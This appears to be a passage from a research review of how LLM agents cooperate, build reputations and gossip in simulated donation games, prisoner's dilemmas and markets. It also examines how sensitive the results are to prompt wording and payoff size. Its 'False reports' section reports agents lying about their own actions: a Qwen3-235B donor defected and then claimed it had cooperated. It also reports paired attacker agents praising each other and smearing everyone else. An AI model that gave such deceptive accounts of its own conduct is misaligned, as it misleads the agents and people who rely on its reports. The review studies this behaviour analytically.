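All the experiments so far assume that the agent behind a name stays the same. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, by Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), shows how easily that can fail. Fifty agents running on Qwen3.5-122B wrote posts and messages to one another on three simulated social platforms, with no task to complete. Each had a fixed persona (a prompt describing its character) and a memory that it wrote as it went along. The agents interacted widely at first but soon narrowed their contacts, until the average agent kept up about three lasting partnerships.

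In a separate world, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, whose answers to a set of personality tests were far from everyone else's. They saved copies of the agents at intervals and swapped parts, such as memory and persona, between this agent and twenty others. Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian's memory, while keeping its own persona, moved its answers about 60% of the way toward the authoritarian's. Giving it the authoritarian's persona, while keeping its own memory, moved them nearly as far.

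They also swapped the memory and conversation history of the authoritarian agent and one ordinary agent, then restarted the simulated world. The authoritarian had stopped doing anything before the swap.

| Memory and conversation history | Persona | Actions on the platforms in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| authoritarian | authoritarian | 0 |
| authoritarian | ordinary | 0 |
| ordinary | ordinary | 49 |
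| ordinary | authoritarian | 4 |

The ordinary agent fell silent when given the silent agent's history. Alisch and colleagues ran unaltered copies of both agents over the same 24 hours for comparison. In each of the altered agent's 45 turns, the text it wrote before acting was closer to that of the silent agent's copy than to that of its own. The swap had a weaker effect in the other direction. The authoritarian persona took only 4 actions when given the ordinary agent's history, which normally led to 49. Silence may be unusually easy to pass on, because a history of doing nothing gives a model little to act on. All twenty recipients had the same donor, world and underlying model.

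Alisch and colleagues compared memory with persona and did not vary the agent's name or measure cooperation, but their results still bear on the value of a stable name. If an operator replaced an agent's memory but kept its handle, its partners would find the same name in their logs and hold the new occupant to a record it knew nothing about. Nobody has yet tried this swap in a game with payoffs, which could show whether an agent honours debts that it knows of only from another agent's memory.

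## Reputation and gossip among agents that rarely or never meet again

When two agents never meet twice, neither can return the other's help or punish its cheating. A selfish agent then has a reason to cooperate only if third parties learn what it did, believe the report and treat it accordingly. In CoopEval's reputation games, the program gave agents this information as a list of actions, and in SODE it also gave them a public score. Other simulations rely more on the agents, which hand down strategies, publish judgements of one another or choose whom to trade with.

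### A donor game played over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents running on the same model play a donation game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the program pairs the agents, each donor chooses how much of its holdings to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors become recipients in the next round. Agents are told to finish with as many units as possible but not that the game lasts 12 rounds, so they cannot reason backwards from the last one.

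Because recipients can give away what they have received, the gains compound. The table shows what the average agent ends up with if every donor always gives the same share of its holdings.

| Share given in every round | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average amount agents have at the end. This measure magnifies differences in generosity, since agents that give 80% end up with about 14 times as much as agents that give 50%.

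Before giving, a donor sees what share its recipient gave in the previous round, what the partner who received that gift had given one round earlier, and so on for up to three rounds. The donor sees only one of the recipient's own donations, but it also learns whether a stingy recipient was responding to a generous partner or a stingy one, which it needs to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Vallinder and Hughes add that, in informal trials, the models could not make use of much longer records.

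They also report that no agent meets the same partner twice. That cannot be exactly right, because each of the 12 agents plays 12 rounds but has only 11 possible partners. But the donor's prompt includes no record of the donor's own earlier encounters, so direct reciprocity can have played little part.

Strategies pass from one generation to the next as text. Before the first round, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence, which the program includes in every later prompt. After the game, the six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice and write their own versions, and the game starts again. The underlying model stays the same through all ten generations.

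This selection rule puts generous agents at a disadvantage because survival depends on rank. A donor that gives up 10 units falls 30 behind its recipient. Generosity can spread only if other agents reward it enough to make up for that gap.

### Why three models diverged

Vallinder and Hughes ran the simulation five times with each of three models. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations on average. The wealth of Gemini 1.5 Flash groups changed little overall, though in several runs it rose and then fell sharply. The wealth of GPT-4o groups declined slightly in all five runs. In the first generation, one GPT-4o agent planned to open by giving 20% of its units. By the tenth, one opened with 6% and another with 1%. A Claude agent's opening gift rose from 40% to 62% over the same generations. Its later gifts followed a weighted average of the chain of earlier donations,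 with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own last donation.

The Claude average combines three runs in which cooperation grew and two in which it failed. First-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups fall into mutual defection when initial generosity is below some threshold. The five runs fit that idea but can't establish it, especially since the closest successful and failed runs started only 3 percentage points apart.

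Reputation may not have caused the rise. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may write a more generous strategy whenever a prompt asks it to improve on an old one, whether or not other agents punish stinginess. Vallinder and Hughes propose testing this by comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population, but they did not run the test.

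Shortening the chain of records gave better evidence that reputation mattered. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared. The mostly newer models in CoopEval's main experiments cooperated no more when shown chained records than when shown simple ones, so the benefit of chained records may not carry over to newer models.

In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Human groups often cooperate more when they have this option. Claude's average wealth rose, Gemini's fell sharply and GPT-4o's barely moved. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Claude's rate comes to about four punishments across five runs, each with ten generations and two games per generation. The threat alone may have kept Claude agents generous, but the extra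 sentence in the prompt or a luckier draw of first-generation strategies could also explain the gain in wealth.

### Public messages instead of a shared record

Zhu and colleagues later used newer models and a stricter game. They object that the program in the generational experiment gave every donor reliable access to other agents' dealings, and that the game had a fixed end, so selfish agents should defect. The second objection is weaker, since those agents did not know when the game would end. In Zhu and colleagues' own donation game, the donor gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 5. Nine agents play 36 encounters, exactly enough for every pair to meet once, but the prompt describes a game that continues indefinitely.

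An encounter with public messages, which Zhu and colleagues call gossip, goes as follows:

1. The program pairs a donor with a recipient it has never met.
2. The donor reads the log of all earlier public messages, its own past encounters and the notes it wrote after them. The prompt warns that the recipient will publish a permanent message about its choice.
3. The donor gives or refuses, with a short justification.
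4. The recipient, the only other agent that sees the choice, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of under 150 words.
5. The message enters the log, and both agents write down what they have learned.

If a later donor draws the first donor as its recipient, it can look up that agent's name in the log and decide whether the agent deserves help.

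### When messages can sustain giving

Selfish agents in this game always defect if only the donor and recipient see a choice. If everyone sees it, giving can last when δ is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.2 here. Zhu and colleagues also prove that universal defection is the only equilibrium if everyone knows in advance which round is last, even if every action is public. With gossip in an endless game, giving can last under the same condition on δ. In the equilibrium they construct, donors help anyone who has never been reported for defecting, and recipients report truthfully. Universal defection is still an equilibrium in this game.

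The truthful reporting depends on recipients being indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A recipient's later income depends on how it behaves as a donor, not on what it writes about others, so it gains nothing either way. A small charge for writing the message, or a small bribe, would be enough to give it a reason not to report truthfully.

The rule in the proof also has a gap, because its threat to punish is not credible. A donor with a clean name is supposed to refuse a known defector, but the defector then truthfully reports the refusal, and everyone refuses the donor from then on. The donor does better to help the defector and keep its clean name. The standing rule from the first section would protect the donor, because the log shows that its recipient already had a bad name. But agents would have to apply that rule themselves, using a message written by the defector being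 punished.

### Results with and without messages

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, mostly from 2025, with δ at 0.99. They also ran a prisoner's dilemma version with five agents, in which both players choose and then publish a message. The figures are cooperation rates averaged over five runs.

| Model | Donation game, no messages | Donation game, messages | Donation game, messages, known end | Prisoner's dilemma, no messages | Prisoner's dilemma, messages |
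|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 91% | 95% |

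Messages raised cooperation for every model in both games, although GPT-4o mini's cooperation had little room to rise in the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini followed the theory almost exactly, cooperating when a good reputation could benefit them later and defecting when it could not. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost as much when it knew the game would end.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while ordinary chat models often cooperate too much. They count Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B as reasoning models but name the "Instruct" versions, which appear to answer without extended reasoning. Reclassifying these two would make the reasoning group more consistent but shrink it to two models. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without reasoning. Both versions defected when the end of the game was known,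 and reasoning made the larger difference in the prisoner's dilemma with messages.

The main prompts also gave the agents a method for checking whether deviating once from a strategy would increase their payoff. Without that hint, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning cooperated in every encounter of the donation game. Kimi K2's cooperation rate fell from 73% to 46% and Llama's from 94% to 58%, while Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%. The results for the weaker models are therefore much less stable than they appear in the table.

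A simulated market shows that good reviews don't help sellers unless buyers act on them. Six sellers choose between high and low quality, and six buyers choose between an expensive customised product, a cheaper standard one and no purchase, then publish reviews. Reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers (reasoning version) from 11% to 99%, and their buyers chose the customised product 95% of the time instead of 8%. Kimi K2 sellers also reached 99%, up from 26%, but their buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time. These sellers paid for quality that few buyers rewarded, and their average payoff fell from 1.05 to 0.76.

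### Agreeing on what a message means

Public messages show other agents what a donor did, and their tone suggests whether it was acceptable. To test how much the words matter, Zhu and colleagues let recipients publish only a 0 or a 1. They explained in one version of the prompt that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, and left the numbers unexplained in the other. The table also includes a much lower discount factor and a test in which donors could publish their own account of what they had done.

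| Model | Written messages, δ = 0.99 | Written messages, δ = 0.1 | 0 or 1, meaning explained | 0 or 1, no explanation | Donor also reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 94% | 27% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 1% | 99% | 20% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% | 52% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 4% | 36% | 19% | 0% |
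| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 24% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 50% | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 92% |

o4-mini cooperated in 20% of encounters without an explanation of the signals and in 99% with one. Without the explanation, one agent reasoned that nobody could enforce reciprocity using signals that had no agreed meaning, so it would lose a point by giving and get nothing in return. A shared convention achieved most of what written messages had achieved.

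Zhu and colleagues still conclude that binary signals cannot replace written gossip, because four of the eight models did worse with the explained signals than with messages. The evidence for that is thin. The other four models did as well or slightly better with the explained signals, and although Qwen3-235B shows the largest gap, 69% against 36%, the standard errors are 24 and 14 points.

At δ = 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2, agents should not give, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B almost stopped giving. At δ = 0.5, well above the threshold, o4-mini gave in 97% of encounters and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning in 80%, but Llama gave in only 1%.

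### False reports

Some agents published falsehoods without being told to. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent thanked a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused. A Qwen3-235B agent falsely accused a cooperative donor of defecting and advised everyone to withhold help. Neither agent had anything to gain, so these look more like errors than deceit. But if agents followed a rule of never again helping a defector, the second message would deprive an innocent donor of all future help.

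Zhu and colleagues also tested agents that always defected. When one such agent published nothing, the others gave to it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In a harder test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, but they may have cooperated much less with one another than they would have without the attack. The game's rules also limit collusion. Two attackers meet only once, and only the recipient then publishes a message, so in the donation game the pair can produce only one false compliment. A larger group of attackers could produce many more.

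Zhu and colleagues credit the defence to agents that check public reports against their own experience. In this game an agent has never met its current partner, but it can learn which report writers are unreliable. If a donor has just refused a recipient, and the recipient later reads praise for that donor, it has reason to doubt whoever wrote the praise.

Letting donors report on themselves did more damage. Cooperation fell from 94% to 15% with Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi K2, and from 69% to zero with Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B donors told the truth in 36% of their reports. One defected in its first encounter and claimed to have cooperated, reasoning that later agents would be unsure whom to believe when the recipient contradicted it. Llama donated in 15% of encounters and reported truthfully in 15%, as one would expect if it lied about every refusal. These agents ended up poorer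 than they would have been by cooperating, because everyone else was doing the same. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini reported truthfully 100% and 97% of the time. Zhu and colleagues describe the system as robust, which is fair for those two models but not for the three whose cooperation collapsed.

### Agents that choose their partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents cut ties as well as judge one another. Their 20 agents run on GPT-4o mini, and the prompt describes half as self-interested and half as altruistic. After each encounter, an agent writes an opinion of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, and another of how it thinks others see it. It then decides whether to stay connected to that partner, and it may gossip about the partner to one other agent. The listener rates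 how credible the gossip is, taking into account its opinion of the gossiper and how much earlier gossip it has found unreliable.

Partners can meet again, so direct and indirect reciprocity both operate. Ren and colleagues tried a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game in which a trustee can break its promise. They then removed parts of the system. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

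| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no written reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only 2 to 4 points, which the design helps explain. Gossip can only make a listener reconsider an agent it has already met, so hearing good things about an unknown agent does not let the listener connect to it. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive. Cooperation fell below 20% only when both reputations and gossip were removed, although Ren and colleagues write that it fell that far without reputations.

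In the last row, GPT-4o mini agents could still remember past encounters, but they defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemma decisions. Even if the self-interested half never cooperated, the half whose prompt called them altruistic could have cooperated only about 18% of the time, assuming both halves played equally often.

Writing down a judgement of every partner made a large difference, but the experiment does not show why. Agents with good reputations may have got better partners, or having to describe how others see them after every encounter may have prompted agents to behave well. Giving agents invented reputations that don't match anyone's behaviour would help distinguish these explanations. The advantage held on other models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the full system reached 95% on both Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10% and 25% without it.

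### Payment records in a simulated labour market

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) sets up a market closer to what developers hope agents will do. Its 25 agents have different skills, such as coding or data analysis. Five agents run on each of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM 4.7 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. In each round, every agent receives tasks that it is not allowed to do itself. It posts them, other agents bid with a price and a plan, and the winner does the work. The agent that posted the task inspects the result and pays between half and all of the winning bid, so it can cheat by underpaying for good work.

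The market records what each agent has paid and received, and bidders can see a poster's record. Every six rounds the program removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. A run lasts 24 rounds, and Liu, Shang and Jin repeated each condition ten times.

About 14% of adequate work earned less than 95% of the agreed price. Some of this underpayment was probably misjudgement. Posters recognised excellent work and complete failures, but for work that scored above zero and below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Underpaying saves the poster money and also makes the contractor look worse than it is, because a contractor's record is the average share of its bids that others have paid.

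Agents traded in both directions far more often than chance would predict. Liu, Shang and Jin measure this as reciprocity, the share of trading links where A has hired B and B has also hired A. They interpret it as a sign of repeated, trusted relationships, but it doesn't count how often the same two agents traded. They give a random baseline of about 8%. In a random network the expected share equals the proportion of possible links in use, and that proportion grew as agents traded with more partners, so 8% may be too low for the later rounds. Return links can also form without trust. A coder that needs data work and a data specialist that needs code will hire each other if each offers the best price.

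The other main finding is that agents with a better payment record finished richer, with a correlation of 0.438, so payment history accounts for about 19% of the variation in final wealth. Liu, Shang and Jin infer that the market eventually pushes out posters that pay unfairly. Reciprocity would produce this correlation, since contractors could avoid bad payers or charge them more, but so would at least four other processes.

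- The models differ in ability. A model that judges work accurately may pay good contractors properly and also choose better ones.
- Good work may lead to both outcomes. A poster that receives good work has reason to pay in full and is also likely to do better from the finished task.
- Wealth may come first, because a rich agent can afford to pay the whole price.
- The program removes the poorest agents and copies the richest, model and skills included, so the surviving population is not a fair sample of payers.

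Hiding payment records in half of the markets would directly test whether fair payers get rich because contractors react to their records. If so, the correlation between fair payment and wealth should weaken when nobody can see the records. *Diagon* can vary the visibility of records, but the published experiments did not hide them.

In one condition they did test, agents could see which model their partner ran on. Trade between model families fell sharply, the largest effect of any change, and neither quality nor wealth improved. This matches the clusters Del Giudice and colleagues found when they labelled agents by family. In another condition, the program replaced three agents every three rounds, six times the usual rate, and both the quality of work and average wealth dropped. Agents that expect to disappear soon have less reason to protect a reputation, but rapid replacement also removes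 experienced agents and erases trading relationships, so the drop cannot be attributed to reputation alone.

### What a new name would be worth

All four systems attach an agent's past to a name, and agents cannot change their names in any of these studies. The studies' tests of false reports are also uneven.

| System | Where an agent learns about a partner | How false information could enter |
|---|---|---|
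| Vallinder and Hughes | the program's chain of donations | it could not |
| Zhu and colleagues | public messages from recipients | mistaken or dishonest messages, tested |
| Ren and colleagues | its own judgements and gossip | dishonest gossip, rated by listeners but not planted as a test |
| Liu, Shang and Jin | payment records | underpayment for good work, measured |

If donors help anyone without a bad report and an agent can return under a new name whenever it likes, defection is better at any discount factor, however carefully the other agents read the log. With the payoffs of Zhu and colleagues, a donor that always gives loses 1 point and then gains 5 as a recipient, while one that refuses and changes its name loses nothing and still gains 5.

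Donors could defend themselves by helping unknown agents less often than agents with a good record. Let q be the chance that a newcomer gets help. Cooperating is then at least as good as repeatedly changing names when

0.99 × 5 − 1 ≥ 0.99 × 5 × q, or q ≤ 0.80.

Honest newcomers would then receive at least a fifth less help than established agents. When everyone starts without a record, as in all these simulations, every agent would also face that suspicion at first, when cooperation is easiest to lose.

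The strategies that agents wrote in Vallinder and Hughes's experiments vary widely in how they treat strangers. The tenth-generation Claude agent described above gave 62% of its units when it had no information, but only 25% to a recipient that had just given nothing. If it treated a renamed agent like a first-round stranger, a freeloader could more than double what it received by changing its name. The GPT-4o agent that opened with 6% would give equally little to a renamed freeloader and an honest newcomer.

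## How far the results depend on wording, stakes and memory format

Most experiments on language-model agents use one prompt wording, one set of payoffs and one format for showing past rounds. Some researchers have kept the game and the model the same and changed only the presentation. In several cases, this changed cooperation more than switching from a fixed partner to changing partners did in CoopEval.

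### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two agents on the same model play a prisoner's dilemma with ten announced rounds. Each agent scored 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Each condition had 30 games. The prompt gave each agent a persona that sought the highest long-term payoff, looked for exploitable patterns in its opponent's play and stayed competitive.

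The researchers varied how the prompt presented the persona, the game and the history, one at a time. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), by the same researchers, gives fuller figures. The table shows the change in cooperation in percentage points.

| Change in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in bullet points, not prose | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
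| Persona in a table, not prose | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Game described in moral terms, not standard ones | +19.3 | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2 |
| Game described in terms of risk, not standard ones | +4.7 | +3.3 | −7.5 | −6.7 |
| Largest gap between any two history formats | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bullet points. Ye and colleagues treat the prose, bullet-point and table personas as equivalent, but their wording differs slightly. The prose describes a participant "focused on maximizing" its payoff, while the bullet points and the table give separate instructions, including one to stay strategic and competitive. Gemini's cooperation fell equally with the bullet points and the table, so the wording may explain its drop. The wording cannot fully explain GPT-5.2's drop, because GPT-5.2 kept cooperating when the same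 instructions were in a table.

The format of the history mattered least. Agents saw the past rounds as a table or as prose, with or without summary statistics, and only GPT-5.2 showed statistically significant differences. All four versions contained every past round, whereas Liu and colleagues found large memory effects when they changed how much history the agents saw.

Even the standard description of the game differed between experiments. The prose persona produced 98.2% cooperation from GPT-5.2 in the persona experiment, but cooperation under the standard description must have been at most 80.7%, since the moral version raised it by 19.3 points. One difference is that the standard description ends with an instruction to maximise total points, which the basic template lacks.

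### One added sentence about the goal

Pal and colleagues tested such instructions by adding one sentence at a time to their neutral prompt, under which all five models had mostly cooperated. They again asked the models for a decision after each possible result of the previous round.

| Added sentence | Resulting strategies |
|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Llama plays grim trigger, the others always defect |
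| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | all five defect almost always |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, GPT-5 plays a random form of win-stay, lose-shift, Llama plays grim trigger |
| "Think about winning" | nearly the same as the previous row |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Claude and GPT-4o always cooperate, the others play Forgiver |
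| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | close to Forgiver, with Gemini nearly always cooperating |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | the same as the previous row |
| "Be a saint" | Llama plays Forgiver, the others always cooperate |
| "Play like a pro" | Claude moves to win-stay, lose-shift and Llama to grim trigger, the others barely change |

The third sentence added almost no information, because the neutral prompt already stated that the final reward was the total number of points. It also made the models worse at earning points. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 earn 3 points each per round under the neutral prompt, while two constant defectors earn 1 each. The models may have read the sentence as referring to points in the current round, or as a hint that the experimenter wanted competition.

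CoopEval, SODE, the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, and Gao and Raffo's games all gave agents a similar goal, so their cooperation rates cannot be compared with those of studies that set no goal, such as Li and Shirado's, even for the same model. Pal and colleagues' result also makes it more likely that the stated goal caused some of the defection in CoopEval's one-shot games, though they tested the sentence only in a repeated game.

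Agents told to maximise do not always defect. CoopEval's agents cooperated 77% of the time with a fixed partner under a similar goal, and GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated with the prose persona. CoopEval used mostly newer models and told them the odds of another round, whereas Pal and colleagues asked models to answer with a single letter and no explanation.

### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

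Changing an agent's stated goal can reasonably change its play, but multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number should not. That number cancels out of the formula for the lowest δ at which cooperation is worthwhile.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this in 10,000 ten-round games between copies of the same model. Their prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and 10 for a lone cooperator. They multiplied the penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, wrote the prompts in five languages, and told each agent it was either cooperative or selfish. The table shows cooperation rates at five of the factors, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all ten.

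| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Gap across all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 41% | 40% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 66% | 65% | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 73% | 68% | 19 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 40% | 41% | 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 65% | 87% | 64 points |

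Grok is the least cooperative of the five models at the smallest payoffs and the most cooperative at the largest, so the ranking of models depends on payoff size. Because payoff size moves the models in different directions, their combined average varies by only 15 points.

Most of the change occurred at or below the original payoffs. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including that models handle numbers such as 0.02 differently from whole numbers, and that the story and the persona were not adjusted to match the stakes. Their design cannot separate these causes.

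The personas sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. When no payoff in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated about 20 points more when told they were cooperative. Averaged over all payoffs, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the interrogation story is the most likely reason for these reversals, because a suspect can cooperate with either a partner in crime or the police.

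The effect of payoffs also varied with the language. Grok's cooperation rose from 14% to 100% between the smallest and largest payoffs in English, while Qwen's stayed between 33% and 41% in French. Differences between languages are hard to interpret because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told agents to maximise a reward. An agent may also misread its goal when the payoffs are small. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier related study, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise its penalties when prompted in Vietnamese with payoffs a tenth of their usual size.

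### Counting strategies as well as cooperative acts

Han and colleagues also compared each agent's ten moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. If exactly one rule fitted every move, they labelled the agent with that rule. If several fitted or none did, they used a small neural network trained on simulated games to pick the closest.

In 94.6% of the games labelled tit-for-tat and 97.1% of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift, the play fitted none of the four rules exactly. Exact matches became rarer as the payoffs grew for four of the five models. For Claude, they fell from 18% of cases at the two smallest payoff factors to 3.5% at the other eight. The researchers therefore describe the labels as resemblances.

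They also report that an agent's own previous move predicted its next one better than its partner's previous move did. This would cast doubt on reciprocity as an explanation for the cooperation, but the calculation pools agents with opposite personas. If half the agents always cooperated and half always defected, each agent's last move would predict its next perfectly, even though no agent was responding to its own past moves. Repeating the calculation separately for each persona would show how much of the result remains.

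### A benchmark that judged cooperation by the wrong game

An experimenter can also misjudge cooperation by overlooking what the prompt left out. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected such a mistake in the first version of their benchmark. One of the benchmark's four games is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, in which agents can exchange messages.

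The first version judged the agents against the prediction for a game with a known last round, which is that players defect in every round. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number, not when the game would end. The agents cooperated in roughly 89% to 95% of valid responses through round 15, and the second version no longer treats this as a departure from equilibrium.

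The prediction does apply to the games of Ye and colleagues, in which players were told there would be ten rounds. With the prose persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds, so it defected in at most 18% of last rounds, even though defecting there would have earned it more whatever its partner did.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a second error in the handling of missing answers. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut some models off before they answered, and the program silently replaced the empty replies with fixed actions. This invalidated the benchmark's profile of Kimi K2 and affected all four games. Ye and colleagues similarly count an unreadable answer as defection after one retry, so a persona format that produced more unreadable answers would look less cooperative. Han and colleagues do the same after three failed attempts, but they check that this happens in no more than 2% of decisions.

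### Which comparisons hold up better

Absolute cooperation rates are the most vulnerable to these problems, especially when a study used only one prompt. A model that cooperates with strangers 40% of the time could do so 20% or 80% of the time with another persona, goal or set of units. Rankings of models are not much more reliable, as Grok's results show, and studies are hard to compare because they usually differ in several of these details at once.

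Wording is less likely to distort a comparison within one study if the prompts differ only in the feature under test. In CoopEval, the sentence "maximise your own total points" may lower cooperation, but it appears in the prompts for both fixed and changing partners. Pal and colleagues' one-shot control and Erlei and Meub's reshuffled seller labels have the same advantage.

A shared prompt protects a comparison only if its wording affects both conditions alike. GPT-5.2's play against a script that always cooperates shows how badly this can fail. Ye and colleagues found that it earned 2 points more per round with the table persona than with the prose one. That is the whole difference between exploiting the script in every round and never doing so. Combined with the rates against a copy, this gives:

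| Persona format | Cooperation with the script | Cooperation with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 98% |
| Table | 0% | 97% |

With the prose persona, GPT-5.2 appeared to treat the script and the copy alike, but with the table the gap between them was 97 points. Part of the reason may be that the prompt described the script as a "fixed external policy" and the copy as another model with the same prompt framing.

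A prompt can also hide an effect by pushing cooperation so close to 0% or 100% that changing the partner can make little difference. This happened with group labels in Chen's costless gifts. The best protection is to repeat the comparison under several wordings, as Chen did, and report whether its direction holds. In CoopEval, the advantage for fixed partners held across five combinations of δ and history length, but those reruns did not vary the wording.

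Ye and colleagues call for stricter checks as claims get stronger, from modest checks for exploratory work to the strictest for policy advice. They also want results from several model families before anyone generalises about "LLM agents". They answer the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to design choices by saying that other fields have standard ways to test for this sensitivity.

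### Familiarity with published games

Language models' training data includes a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so their play may partly repeat that material. Pal and colleagues' neutral prompt disguised the game but kept its standard payoffs, and most of the models played strategies that already have names in the literature. When the models were shown two previous rounds instead of one, a case much less has been written about, Gemini's and Llama's strategies were no longer equilibria. Han and colleagues' results could also fit this explanation, since fractional payoffs are rarer than whole numbers in published games.

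Pechon-Elkins and Chun mention a similar concern about tests in which a model must infer what someone else believes. Models did well on famous examples, but in one earlier study small changes to the task made their performance collapse.

The best reply is that agents also respond to facts that exist only in their prompts. Chen's agents could not have learned from published games whether A7 had been generous, yet many models gave according to A7's record. CoopEval's agents likewise used the records of changing partners to single out recent defectors. Models are also unlikely to have seen "be a saint" as an instruction for this game, but they became more cooperative when Pal and colleagues added it to the prompt.

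Familiarity with the game can therefore explain a model's opening move, its general level of cooperation and perhaps the rule it follows, but not how it tells one partner from another. A rule learned from books is no less real, since many people learned tit-for-tat that way too. The practical worry is that an agent might reciprocate in a game it recognises but not in a purchase or negotiation with the same incentives. Han and colleagues propose a version of their game that ranks the outcomes in words, without numbers, which would keep the incentives but remove the familiar payoffs.
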